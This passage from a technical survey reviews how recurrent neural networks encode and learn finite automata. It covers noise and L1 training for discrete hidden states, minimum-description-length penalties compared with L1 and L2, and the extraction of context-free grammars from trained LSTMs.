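A test on strings of up to ten letters would find no errors in either case. The failure takes longer to appear when the input exceeds the limit by less. An input only 0.00001 beyond the limit takes more than a thousand steps to flip the bit.

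### From one bit to any automaton

*Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) proved that for every finite automaton one can construct a smooth recurrent network that agrees with it on strings of any length. These networks are second-order, like those of Giles and colleagues, and have one hidden unit for each state plus one that indicates whether the network accepts the string. Each unit's output ranges from 0 to 1, and the unit for the current state should be near 1 while the other state units are near 0.

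Every weight is −H, 0 or H, where the designer chooses H, and every unit has a constant input of −H/2. When a letter takes the automaton from one state to another, the unit for the new state receives H from the old one, which brings its total input to H/2 and switches it on. The unit for the old state receives −H from itself, which brings its total input to −3H/2 and switches it off. The remaining state units receive about −H/2 and stay off. With H = 8, the new unit's output is about 0.98 and the remaining units' outputs are about 0.02. The network for Tomita 4 needs five units and at most 24 weights.

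Because an off unit outputs 0.02 rather than zero, it sends a small unwanted signal to the unit for whichever state its own state leads to on the current letter. These signals can add up and gradually turn on a unit that should be off. With one unwanted signal, H must exceed 4 to prevent this. The condition is equivalent to a self-weight above 1 in the one-unit example, because rescaling the outputs to run from −1 to 1 turns the update into tanh(Hh/4). With H = 8, Omlin and Giles's worst-case analysis allows two unwanted signals but not four.

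Real automata are usually easier to encode than the worst case. Omlin and Giles encoded a random automaton with 100 states and tested it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 letters each. The network made no errors once H exceeded 6.3. In a companion paper, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, they found that random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states all needed nearly the same H. Only extreme automata, such as those with a great many states leading to the same one, needed an H that grew with their size. They also worked out how large random weights on all the other connections can be without disturbing the encoding.

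Units that output exactly 0 or 1 avoid unwanted signals. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* shows how to build automata with probabilities on their transitions from these threshold units, provided each letter leads from a given state to only one next state. The construction uses one unit for each pair of a state and a letter, so an automaton as large as that of Tomita 4 would need eight. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* describes a 1997 theorem by Šíma that smooth units can stably imitate any network of threshold units on inputs of any length. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) also uses two stable values of a smooth unit to encode automata, in a newer second-order design.

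In all these constructions, someone who already knew the automaton chose the weights. The constructions prove that smooth networks can have permanently discrete states, but not that training produces them. Omlin and Giles note that trained networks often do worse as strings get longer, and attribute this to the gradual breakdown of the networks' internal states.

### Training with noise and an L1 penalty

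Weight penalties alone make permanent memory harder to maintain. If the self-weight in the one-unit example falls from 2 to below 1, the two stable values disappear and every starting value decays to zero. Marzouk shows more generally that reading a letter can multiply the distance between two hidden states by at most the square root of the sum of the squared recurrent weights. An L2 penalty shrinks this sum. Once it is below 1, the effect of early letters fades, as in the small-weight networks that Tiňo and colleagues analysed.

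Marzouk describes such a network as converging to a one-state automaton, which is a slight overstatement because the most recent letters can still change the answer. Marzouk also conjectures that finite automata approximate networks with small weights well, which might explain why hidden states form clusters. This is plausible for languages that depend on recent letters. But permanent memory requires a network to shrink distances within each cell and stretch them between cells, and limiting the overall size of the weights encourages only shrinking.

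Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, combined an L1 penalty with noise that pushes in the opposite direction. They used simple recurrent networks with 20 tanh units and applied the penalty to all weights with a coefficient of 0.0004. At each step, they added noise to each unit's input before applying tanh. The noise was the unit's previous value multiplied by a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

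Noise favours extreme outputs because tanh is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. If a unit's total input is 0, adding 0.3 changes its output from 0 to 0.29. If the total input is 3, the same addition changes the output only from 0.995 to 0.997. A unit therefore needs a large positive or negative input to give a reliable signal. A typical unit's outputs covered the whole range from −1 to 1 in a network trained without noise, but only the two extremes in one trained with noise.

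A unit that stores a bit through its connection to itself shows how the noise and the penalty interact. With self-weight w and noise X, its update is tanh(wh + Xh), which equals tanh((w + X)h), so the bit flips whenever X is below −w. For w = 2, this happens on 2.3% of steps. The chance of at least one flip is about 44% over 25 steps, which is how far back the training procedure traced errors. Raising w to 4 reduces that chance to less than 0.1% and adds only 0.0008 to the penalty. The larger weight is easily worth the added penalty if the bit helps with the task; otherwise, the penalty can shrink the weight to zero.

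The noise has to scale with the unit's own activity, because noise of a fixed size would also disturb inactive units, pushing them away from zero while the penalty pulled them towards it. With scaled noise, a unit at zero receives no noise. Each unit can settle at zero, fully on or fully off, and nothing favours the values in between.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, two other regular languages, and the addition of numbers in base 2 and base 4. They joined the strings into a long stream with a separator between them, and the network had to give an answer after every symbol. Accuracy reached 100% on the training and validation data for every problem.

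For Tomita 3, which forbids an odd run of b's after an odd run of a's, only four of the 20 units were active, and each was always close to −1 or 1. Only eight of the 16 possible patterns occurred, and these were the network's clusters. From any given cluster, each symbol took all the observed points to the same next cluster. They tabulated these transitions, minimised the resulting automaton, and got the correct five-state one. They report that the same procedure gave the right automaton for every problem. Unlike the older partitioning methods, it didn't require choosing a grid size or a number of clusters.

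The addition network for base 4 had six active units and 14 clusters. Only one of its units sent signals back into the hidden layer, and the researchers concluded that this unit presumably held the carry, the only information that has to pass from one digit to the next. The sparse weights made that role easy to spot.

They then tested stability in two ways. The first test used strings of a million symbols, although training strings had at most 100. For each problem, they trained 20 networks and ran each on 100 of these long strings. They illustrate the results with Tomita 3 and the language of strings that start with b and end with a, which requires remembering the first letter indefinitely. Their networks' accuracy stayed at 100% throughout, which makes slow drift unlikely. In the one-unit example, a constant input above the limit would flip the bit within a million steps unless it exceeded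 the limit by only about a hundred-billionth or less. A standard LSTM began to make mistakes at around 300,000 symbols on Tomita 3 and much earlier on the other language.

In the second test, they placed a network in one of its clusters, added random noise to the hidden state, and let it read more symbols. They tried every cluster, every string of five symbols, and three noise levels up to 0.2. The hidden states converged on the correct cluster centres within a few steps. This is good evidence that the cells are closed, although a sample of points can't prove it. One could prove it by putting a box around each cluster and calculating where each symbol takes the box, as in the one-unit example. For the Tomita 3 network, 24 successful checks would be enough.

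Oliva and Lago-Fernández call their results mainly qualitative, and they analyse only two of the problems in detail. They trained each network until it reached 100% accuracy, so the results give little evidence of how reliably the method learns. The LSTM differs from their networks in both architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the stability came from the noise and how much from the penalty. They also don't say whether the noise stayed on during the long tests, which matters a great deal in theory.

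### What noise requires and what it rules out

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, shows that a noise-tolerant network must have something like closed cells. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* summarises the result: a network that robustly imitates a finite automaton must have a separate region of hidden states for each of the automaton's states. Each region has some volume, so a small error need not move the hidden state out of it. A region can be taken to include every hidden state from which the network would behave as the automaton does from the corresponding state, so it may contain several clusters. The eight clusters and five states for Tomita 3 are therefore consistent with the theorem.

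Casey also concluded that networks with noise in their hidden states can perform only finite-state computations, so none could recognise balanced brackets at every depth. The original proof was technically incorrect. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) restated the underlying theorem more generally and corrected the proof.

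Networks trained without a method that encourages discrete states may not separate the automaton's states so cleanly. *Representing Formal Languages* describes a search for a simple function that converts a trained network's hidden states into states of the minimal automaton. The search found one, but it recovered only "superstates", each of which combined a small set of the automaton's states. This doesn't contradict Casey, because a more complicated function might still separate them, but it does mean that a network can learn a regular language without every state being easy to read from its hidden states.

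Noise with no upper limit has a different effect. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, studied networks in which every unit receives Gaussian noise, which is usually small but can occasionally be very large. They required the probability of a correct answer to exceed one half by a fixed margin on every string, however long. They proved that such networks can recognise a language exactly when it consists of finitely many strings plus all strings with one of finitely many endings. The networks can therefore recognise "ends with 0", but not "begins with 0", Tomita 1 or Tomita 4.

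The proof relies on the noise having at least some fixed chance, c, at every step of moving the hidden state to a place that doesn't depend on where it was before. The influence of earlier letters is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − c at each step. A smaller c delays this loss but doesn't prevent it. For example, a stored bit with a one in a million chance of flipping at each step is still correct 91% of the time after 100,000 steps, but only 57% of the time after a million and about 50%, the same as chance, after ten million.

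Maass and Sontag note, citing earlier work by Maass and Orponen, that networks can recognise every regular language if the noise has a small enough upper limit. In the one-unit example, disturbances that never exceed 0.533 can't flip the bit, but Gaussian noise eventually produces one that does.

Maass and Sontag's theorem doesn't directly cover the noise that Oliva and Lago-Fernández used, because that noise depends on each unit's activity. But a unit that stores a bit would still eventually lose it if the noise stayed on. Even with a self-weight of 5, the bit would flip about once every 3.5 million steps. For permanent memory, it therefore makes sense to use the noise only during training.

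### Building the states into the network

Another option is to make the network compute with discrete states. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, presented DOLCE, a recurrent network that clusters its own hidden states while it learns. They assume that the task needs finitely many true states, and that the hidden state is one of these plus noise from inaccurate weights. After each letter, DOLCE estimates which true state it is in and uses this estimate in place of the original hidden state.

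Replacing each hidden value with the nearest cluster centre would prevent ordinary training, because a small change in the weights would usually leave the output unchanged and occasionally make it jump. DOLCE therefore begins with a weighted average of the centres, giving nearer centres more weight. Suppose two equally common centres lie at 0 and 1 and the hidden value is 0.4. If the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, DOLCE replaces 0.4 with about 0.40, which is almost no change. With a standard deviation of 0.2 the replacement is 0.08, and with 0.1 it is 0.00005. DOLCE reduces the assumed noise as the training error falls, so the hidden states become fully discrete as the error approaches zero.

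DOLCE also regularises the number of states instead of the weights. Training starts with more centres than the task should need, and a penalty on the entropy of their frequencies discourages using many centres equally often, so unnecessary centres tend to fall out of use.

Das and Mozer compared two versions of DOLCE with three alternatives on the Tomita grammars: a network without clustering, a network that rounded each hidden state to the nearest corner of a cube during training, and a network with hidden states clustered only after training. Each language had 50 to 150 training strings, with a maximum length of five to ten symbols, and they averaged the errors on 3,000 new strings over ten runs. Both versions of DOLCE outperformed the alternatives. The better version adjusted its clusters to reduce errors on the task, while the other used a standard clustering algorithm that ignored them.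 Das and Mozer replaced runs that failed to learn the training data, so the comparison covers only successful runs. They measured accuracy but did not count how many extracted automata were correct.

Once DOLCE's hidden states are fully discrete, extraction is almost trivial. With ten centres and two letters, it means running the network once for each of the 20 combinations and recording which centre comes next. Kolen's objection to regions chosen by an observer no longer applies, because the network itself computes with these states.

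Later designs make the hidden state discrete in other ways. State-regularised recurrent networks pull it towards one of a fixed number of learned centres at every step, so the number of centres limits the size of the automaton. Quantised bottleneck networks pass it through a layer whose units can take only a few values, such as −1, 0 and 1. Ten three-valued units can form 59,049 patterns, so the automaton may need a lot of minimising. Ginn and colleagues used a training penalty that is a milder version of the same idea.

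A network built with discrete states can always be described by an automaton, even if an automaton doesn't suit the task. Das and Mozer also tried DOLCE on predicting the next operation in records of software development. They thought a small automaton was unlikely to describe this task well, but in their initial results DOLCE's predictions were at least three times as accurate as those of an ordinary recurrent network. An automaton extracted from that version of DOLCE could match it exactly and still describe poorly how people develop software.

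## Does penalising large or numerous weights lead training to the correct grammar?

An L1 penalty, combined with noise, helped Oliva and Lago-Fernández's networks settle into the discrete states of regular languages. But penalising weights doesn't necessarily lead to the correct grammar, because a network with few, small weights can still contain a lot of information.

### One small weight can store a data set

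A single weight can store a whole training set. If the training set written in binary is 0110100…, the weight can be 0.0110100… in binary, which is less than 1 however large the data set is. A recurrent unit can read the digits back one at a time by doubling the number at each step and dropping anything before the point, as in Kolen's example of a chaotic system. Such a network could reproduce its training strings perfectly without having learned any grammar, yet an L1 or L2 penalty on the weight that holds the data would add less than λ to the loss.

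Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) use a similar example in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* to argue that the size of a weight is a poor measure of its complexity. They concede that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, would probably never find such a weight. In practice, a 32-bit weight can also store at most 32 bits of information. A more realistic worry is that many weights each store a little information about chance features of the training sample.

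### Counting bits

The minimum description length (MDL) objective penalises this information directly. It is the sum |H| + |D:H|, the bits needed to describe the network plus those needed to describe the data with the network's help. If the network gives the next symbol a probability of q, an ideal code uses −log₂ q bits for it, so a symbol with probability 1/8 takes three bits. The total over the data is the cross-entropy loss that language models ordinarily minimise. MDL therefore amounts to ordinary training with |H| as the penalty.

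The language aⁿbⁿ consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Suppose that after each a, another a follows with probability 0.7 and the first b with probability 0.3. The first b determines the rest of the string, which therefore adds no bits. Each uncertain choice takes 0.881 bits on average, and a string has 3.33 such choices on average, so a perfect network needs an average of 2.94 bits per string, the lowest any network can achieve over the whole language.

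Short descriptions protect against overfitting. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, so a short rule is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. Counting weights is a crude way to measure description length, since the description length of a network stored with b bits per weight is proportional to its number of weights.

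The value of |H| depends on the code. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by codes for the numerator and denominator. To code a whole number, they write it in binary and put a 0 in front, preceded by as many 1s as the number has binary digits. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The 1s tell the reader where the number ends. Two weights that Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, use as an illustration then compare as follows:

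| Weight | Fraction | Bits | L1 penalty (λ = 1) | L2 penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 1 + 23 + 33 = 57 | 0.02234 | 0.0005 |

L1 and L2 penalise the smaller weight less than the larger one, but the code used by Abudy and colleagues gives the smaller weight more than four times the penalty of the larger. They also count the bits needed to list the network's units, activation functions and connections. They chose the code to match an intuitive notion of simplicity, and another code could rank some networks differently.

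### Why L1 can help with states but not with counting

A network can recognise aⁿbⁿ with a single counter that adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. Suppose the network multiplies the old count by a weight w before each update. The count is exact only if w = 1. With w = 0.999, the count after n a's and n b's, which should be zero, is:

| n | 10 | 20 | 23 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
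| Final count | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −2.4 | −9.1 |

If the network rounds the count to the nearest whole number, it classifies every string correctly up to n = 22. From n = 23, the rounded count reaches zero too early, so the network accepts strings with a b missing. Only about one string in 2,600 is that long under the probabilities above, so a training set of 500 strings probably contains none. Shrinking w slightly therefore reduces an L1 or L2 penalty with almost no loss of fit to the data.

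A network can tolerate small errors better when it recognises a regular language than when it implements a counter, because the errors can disappear within the region of hidden states for each automaton state. The weights therefore don't need exact values, and an L1 penalty can remove unnecessary connections without disrupting the rest of the network. A counter has to distinguish an unlimited number of values, and nothing corrects its errors.

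Lan and colleagues studied this problem in LSTMs. An LSTM multiplies its memory by a "forget gate" between 0 and 1, so exact counting requires the gate to be as close to 1 as possible. An input of 5 to the gate's sigmoid function gives 0.993, which would shrink a stored number by about half over 100 steps. Lan and colleagues built an exact LSTM for aⁿbⁿ by hand, using weights of 127, which are large enough that the computer rounds the gate values to 0 or 1.

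They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the penalty, the amount of data and other settings. The network that did best on validation data had no weight penalty. Its training strings went up to n = 21, and it was correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few, just like the leaking counter. Lan and colleagues then searched the weights around this network and around the exact one for the lowest value of each objective:

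| Objective | Near the exact network | Near the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 (λ = 1) | 2,480 | 163 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 (λ = 1) | 372,000 | 420 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The two networks fit the training data almost equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. L1 and L2 favour the network that miscounts, and MDL favours the exact one. Part of the difference in penalty comes from the choice of 127, since an input of about 20 would already give an output that rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

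The same search found that MDL was lowest at the exact network, while L1 and L2 were lower at other networks. This is weaker evidence for MDL than it seems, because the exact network's weights are round numbers, and almost any random step away from them produces long fractions, which MDL penalises heavily. An incorrect network with round weights could easily have a lower MDL than the networks around it for the same reason.

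### Starting from an exact network

Gradient descent can't minimise |H|, because |H| jumps when a weight changes slightly. In 2022, Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm to evolve small recurrent networks. According to Abudy and colleagues, this method produced perfect networks for several languages but failed on Dyck-2, the language of balanced strings with two kinds of brackets, because the search was too limited.

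Abudy and colleagues therefore tested the objective separately from the search. They started with an exact "golden" network for each of six languages and checked whether optimisation would keep it. A golden network had to give every possible next symbol its true probability, not just identify the most likely one. The languages were aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 (balanced brackets of one and two kinds), nested additions such as ((1+1)+1), and Toy-English, which has sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

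In their main experiment, the genetic algorithm started from a population of random networks plus a copy of the golden network. It repeatedly picked two networks and replaced the one with the worse score with a randomly changed copy of the other. A change could add or remove units and connections, alter weights, or replace an activation function. When there was no penalty, they capped |H| at three times the golden network's value to stop networks from growing indefinitely.

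The table shows how far each final network's loss on test strings was from the theoretical optimum. An asterisk means the network gave zero probability to some symbol that occurred.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2%* | 11.4%* | 13.0%* |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2%* | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 7.5%* | 10.7%* | 15.1%* |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0% | 16.1%* | 21.3%* | 12.5%* |
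| Nested addition | −0.4% | 1.0%* | 1.4%* | 7.0%* |
| Toy-English | 2.0%* | 12.6%* | 21.0%* | 39.4%* |

A symbol with probability zero would take infinitely many bits to encode, so Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, which takes about 33 bits. The sizes of the starred figures depend partly on that choice.

On four of the six languages, the network chosen with L1 had both smaller total weights and a better fit to the training data than the golden network, so an L1 penalty of any strength would have ranked it above the golden one. On the other two, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, a stronger penalty might have changed the result. These comparisons do not rule out a different exact network with smaller weights.

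### How far the evidence goes

Abudy and colleagues also fixed the architecture and let the genetic algorithm change only weights and biases. No deviation on the three simplest languages was then above 1.3%, but L2 did worse than before on nested addition and Toy-English:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
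| Dyck-1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.0% | 2.8%* | 11.2%* | 19.5%* |
| Nested addition | 0.1% | 0.4%* | 5.1%* | 21.3%* |
| Toy-English | 0.8% | 12.7%* | 39.3%* | 38.4%* |

On the three simplest languages, training with no penalty was now almost as good as MDL. Much of MDL's earlier advantage on these languages must have come from limiting the network's growth, which L1 and L2 barely penalise if the new weights are small. MDL still did best on the other three languages.

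A small deviation doesn't prove that a network counts correctly, though. The test weights each string by its true probability, and only about one aⁿbⁿ string in 44,000 has n above 30. Even if a network gave probability zero to one correct symbol in every such string, its score would worsen by only about 0.03%. The tests for Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 include no strings longer than ten symbols, so brackets are never nested more than five deep, and a finite automaton could handle all of the strings.

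MDL didn't always keep the exact solution either. For Dyck-2, when the architecture could change, the search replaced the golden network with an inexact one:

| Dyck-2 network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | 579 | 2,122 | 2,701 |
| Found by MDL, architecture fixed | 490 | 2,122 | 2,612 |
| Found by MDL, architecture free | 327 | 2,130 | 2,457 |

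The inexact network has the shortest total description, so the search did not fail here. With only 500 training strings, the better fit of an exact network does not make up for its extra bits. The inexact network needs about 0.05 bits more per string to encode the test strings, so with a few thousand training strings the exact, 490-bit network would probably have the shorter total description. For Toy-English, MDL found a network less than half the size of the golden one. It fitted the training data slightly better but gave at least one valid sentence a probability of zero. MDL minimises the combined length of the network and the training data encoded with it, and the network that achieves this need not implement the correct grammar.

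Abudy and colleagues also trained golden networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 by gradient descent. On Dyck-1, the deviation rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. The penalised networks also fitted the training data worse than they had before training, which suggests that λ = 1, the only penalty strength they tried, was too high. They couldn't run MDL in this experiment, so their claim that it works with any optimisation algorithm is untested for gradient descent, which nearly everyone uses. Each experiment used a single random seed, and every search began with the golden network already in the population. The results are good evidence that L1 and L2 can favour moving away from an exact solution, but they don't show that MDL would lead ordinary training to one.

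### Description lengths for gradient descent

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for a description length that is differentiable and depends less on an arbitrary code. They started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Switching to another general-purpose programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program can include an interpreter for the old language. But no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't run every program.

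Shaw and colleagues therefore defined an "asymptotically optimal" family of codes. As transformers in the family get more layers and longer contexts, the shortest total description of any data set must become at least as short as the best program could achieve, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data. They proved that such a family exists by constructing transformers that interpret programs:

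1. Fix the main weights so that the transformer imitates a universal Turing machine.
2. Store a program in the vectors for some extra symbols placed before the input.
3. Charge one bit for each bit of the program, and only a constant amount for the interpreter.

The code for this proof is built around one Turing machine, so Shaw and colleagues also constructed a differentiable version. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and penalises the precision that the weight needs. For example, if the prior distribution is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, a weight near zero that needs a precision of about 0.01 takes about six bits, and one that can vary by 0.5 takes about half a bit. Shaw and colleagues allowed the prior to have several peaks, so that weights clustered around a few shared values take few bits. They proved that this version is asymptotically optimal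 too.

These theorems are about the minimum of the objective, not about whether training can find it. Shaw and colleagues tested that on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. A two-state automaton can do this, but transformers trained in the usual way tend to fail on longer strings. One of their transformers began from weights compiled from a hand-written program, and the others from random weights:

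| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the network | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective clearly favours the network that generalises, but gradient descent from random weights reached a network whose description was more than 3,000 times as long. In a simpler test, the learned distribution of weights collapsed into a single peak, so weights that took only a few precise values required a long description. This may be one reason training failed on parity.

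A model whose score is close to the minimum may be good enough, depending on how the gap is measured. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied predictors that repeatedly choose a model with a nearly minimal value of λ|H| + |D:H|, assuming that the true model is among the candidates. If λ is at least 1 and the score is always within a fixed number of bits of the minimum, the total expected squared error is finite, even over an infinite sequence. Staying within a fixed percentage of the minimum does not guarantee this, because the permitted gap grows with the data (1% of a million bits is already 10,000 bits) and can keep an incorrect model acceptable indefinitely.

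A λ below 1 can also fail, because it penalises memorising too little. Suppose the data are n fair coin flips. The true model takes n bits to encode the data, while a model that lists the flips takes about n bits to describe and none to encode the data. With λ = 0.5, the list's weighted total is only about n/2 bits, which is less than the true model's total of at least n.

Prequential coding can also measure description length, without a code designed for the weights. A learner predicts each example before training on it, and the method adds up the bits needed to encode the examples using these predictions. The regret is this total minus the bits needed to encode the same data using the final trained network. If the two totals are 1,600 and 1,530 bits, the regret is 70 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that prequential regret can give an upper bound on the description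 length of the trained parameters, measured against the distribution of parameters that the learning algorithm tends to produce. Regret could be used to compare networks trained with different penalties, since calculating it requires only their predictions.

### When small weights do mean short programs

The argument about storing a data set in one weight depends on unlimited precision. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) instead restricts every weight to multiples of a fixed step size. It considers looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and have a growing memory. For these networks, the smallest L1 or L2 penalty needed to compute a function is asymptotically proportional to K/log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

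With fixed precision, each weight's value can hold only a limited number of bits, so most of the information is in which connections are non-zero. Choosing one connection among about a million takes some 20 bits, so a program of a million bits needs roughly 50,000 non-zero weights. Each of these adds at least a minimum amount to the penalty. A few tiny weights therefore can't encode a long program, and minimising the penalty also minimises program length, at least approximately.

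Musat's theorem weakens the general argument against L1 and L2 but doesn't contradict the experiments on small languages. It describes the limit of very complex functions and doesn't cover how training reaches a minimum. It is also less informative when weights have high precision. If weights are multiples of one millionth, a weight of 1 adds as much to an L1 penalty as a million of the smallest nonzero weights, although it takes very few bits to describe.

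### Moving the counter out of the network

Gradient descent can also reach exact solutions without a change to the penalty. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, gave a small recurrent controller an unlimited grid where it could read, write and move. They trained it on records of an expert program's actions, without showing it the program's internal states. The loss was the squared error in predicting the next action, with no description-length term.

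After training on 25 records of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, the controller passed tests with 5,000-digit numbers. The digits stay on the grid, so the controller needs only finitely many states even though the task is unbounded. Recurrent networks can solve this kind of problem with discrete states.

Papazov and colleagues extracted finite controllers from trained neural controllers and proved that the extracted controllers correctly add and multiply numbers of any length. Their proofs for the neural controllers also require assumptions about stability, which they checked only by experiment.

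## Can grammars with nesting be recovered?

Papazov and colleagues could describe their controllers with finitely many states because the grid held everything that could grow without limit. An ordinary recurrent network has only its hidden state for memory. If it has learned to recognise balanced brackets, a finite automaton can match it only up to some depth of nesting, and a context-free grammar seems the natural short description. Two methods extract such grammars from ordinary recurrent networks, but both get the nesting rules partly from their own assumptions, so further tests are needed to find out whether the network follows those rules too.

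### Why L* is not enough

L* never finishes on balanced brackets, because each number of unclosed brackets needs its own state. Random testing also rarely finds the counterexamples L* needs to learn deeper nesting. In a thesis at Leiden University, Zuurmond combined L* with random testing and found that it learned regular languages accurately but struggled with context-free ones, because the tests were a poor substitute for equivalence queries.

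Learning grammars directly would raise other problems. A regular language has one smallest automaton, but infinitely many grammars generate the same context-free language, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two grammars generate the same language. Yes-or-no answers about whole strings also don't show which symbols belong together. In the 1990s, Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every context-free language from membership and equivalence queries. Extraction methods therefore cover only some context-free languages or require extra information about the nesting.

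### Finding the pattern in a growing automaton

Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the sequence of automata that L* proposes as it runs. On balanced brackets, each counterexample tends to add one level of nesting, so successive automata approximate the language increasingly well. Yellin and Weiss look for a rule that turns each automaton into the next, and assume that the pattern continues indefinitely.

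Let a be an opening bracket and b a closing one. An ideal run would produce the automata below, in which state 0 is both the starting state and the only accepting state. The table leaves out the dead state.

| Automaton | States | New transitions | Deepest nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1 | a from 0 to 1, b from 1 to 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 2 | a from 1 to 2, b from 2 to 1 | 2 |
| Third | 0, 1, 2, 3 | a from 2 to 3, b from 3 to 2 | 3 |

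The algorithm compares each automaton with the one before:

1. The first automaton is a loop that reads ab. Record this loop as a possible starting piece.
2. Walk through the first and second automata together. State 2 and its two transitions are new, and they form another ab loop, attached at state 1. This is the point where the two halves of the first loop, a and b, meet. Record the rule that an ab loop can have another ab loop attached at its midpoint.
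3. Compare the second and third automata. The new piece is an ab loop attached at state 2, the midpoint of the previous loop. The existing rule already explains this step.

The algorithm then translates the rule into a grammar. After merging redundant symbols, the result is "S becomes L, or SS" and "L becomes ab, or aSb", which generates every balanced string except the empty one. For two kinds of brackets, the automatic translation gives 12 rules with 10 auxiliary symbols, although four rules and one symbol would be enough.

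The language aⁿbⁿ needs a different type of rule, because attaching a loop would also allow strings like aababb. This rule adds a path that the automaton can take only once, so the second automaton accepts ab and aabb, and the third also accepts aaabbb.

Yellin and Weiss proved that if a minimal set of such rules generates a sequence of automata, that set is unique and their algorithm finds it. The rules can express all balanced-bracket languages, including those in which short strings replace single brackets. They can't express some context-free languages, such as the language of strings that consist of a sequence, a marker and the same sequence reversed.

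### How well it works on trained networks

A trained network rarely gives such a clean sequence. The first few automata, which L* bases on very short strings, often have completely the wrong structure. Later ones contain pieces that come from the network's mistakes or from the way L* works. Yellin and Weiss filter these out by requiring a piece to appear as the new part of an automaton at least twice before it can be used in a rule, since mistakes seldom repeat. Without this threshold the results were much worse, and with a higher one the method often missed correct rules.

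They tested 15 languages. For each, they generated 10,000 strings from a known grammar and trained a small LSTM, with ten hidden units in each of two layers, to predict the next symbol. A probability threshold turned the LSTM's predictions into accept or reject answers. They ran L* for up to 1,000 seconds and compared the final grammar with the known one by hand.

| Type of language | Example | Languages | Correct grammars |
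|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of two patterns | aaabbb | 6 | 4 |
| Balanced brackets of two, three or four kinds | ([]) | 3 | 2, and 1 nearly correct |
| Short strings in place of brackets | abcdevwxyz | 2 | 1 |
| Two kinds of bracket that must alternate | [([])] | 1 | 1 |
| Brackets mixed with other letters | (a(b)c) | 3 | 2 |

Three of the four failures had the same cause. In those languages, an opening or closing part could take either of two forms, such as ab or cd. L* added the two forms at different steps, and the algorithm couldn't combine those steps into one rule. In the fourth failure, the automata wrongly required the letter d inside every pair of brackets, and the grammar didn't keep the brackets balanced.

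Some of the successes were narrow. For the language with one kind of bracket mixed with other letters, the algorithm found six candidate pieces in nine automata and kept only one. That piece appeared only twice, and if it had appeared once, the algorithm would have recovered no grammar. Yellin and Weiss used a single sequence of automata from a single network for each language, and suggest combining several.

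"Correct" means that the extracted grammar matches the one behind the training data. If the network fails on deep nesting, a correct grammar can't also match the network. Yellin and Weiss say they want a grammar that goes beyond what the network has learned, and they propose using it to help the network with deeply nested strings. In Zhou's terms, this is extraction "using" a network.

### Learning trees instead of strings

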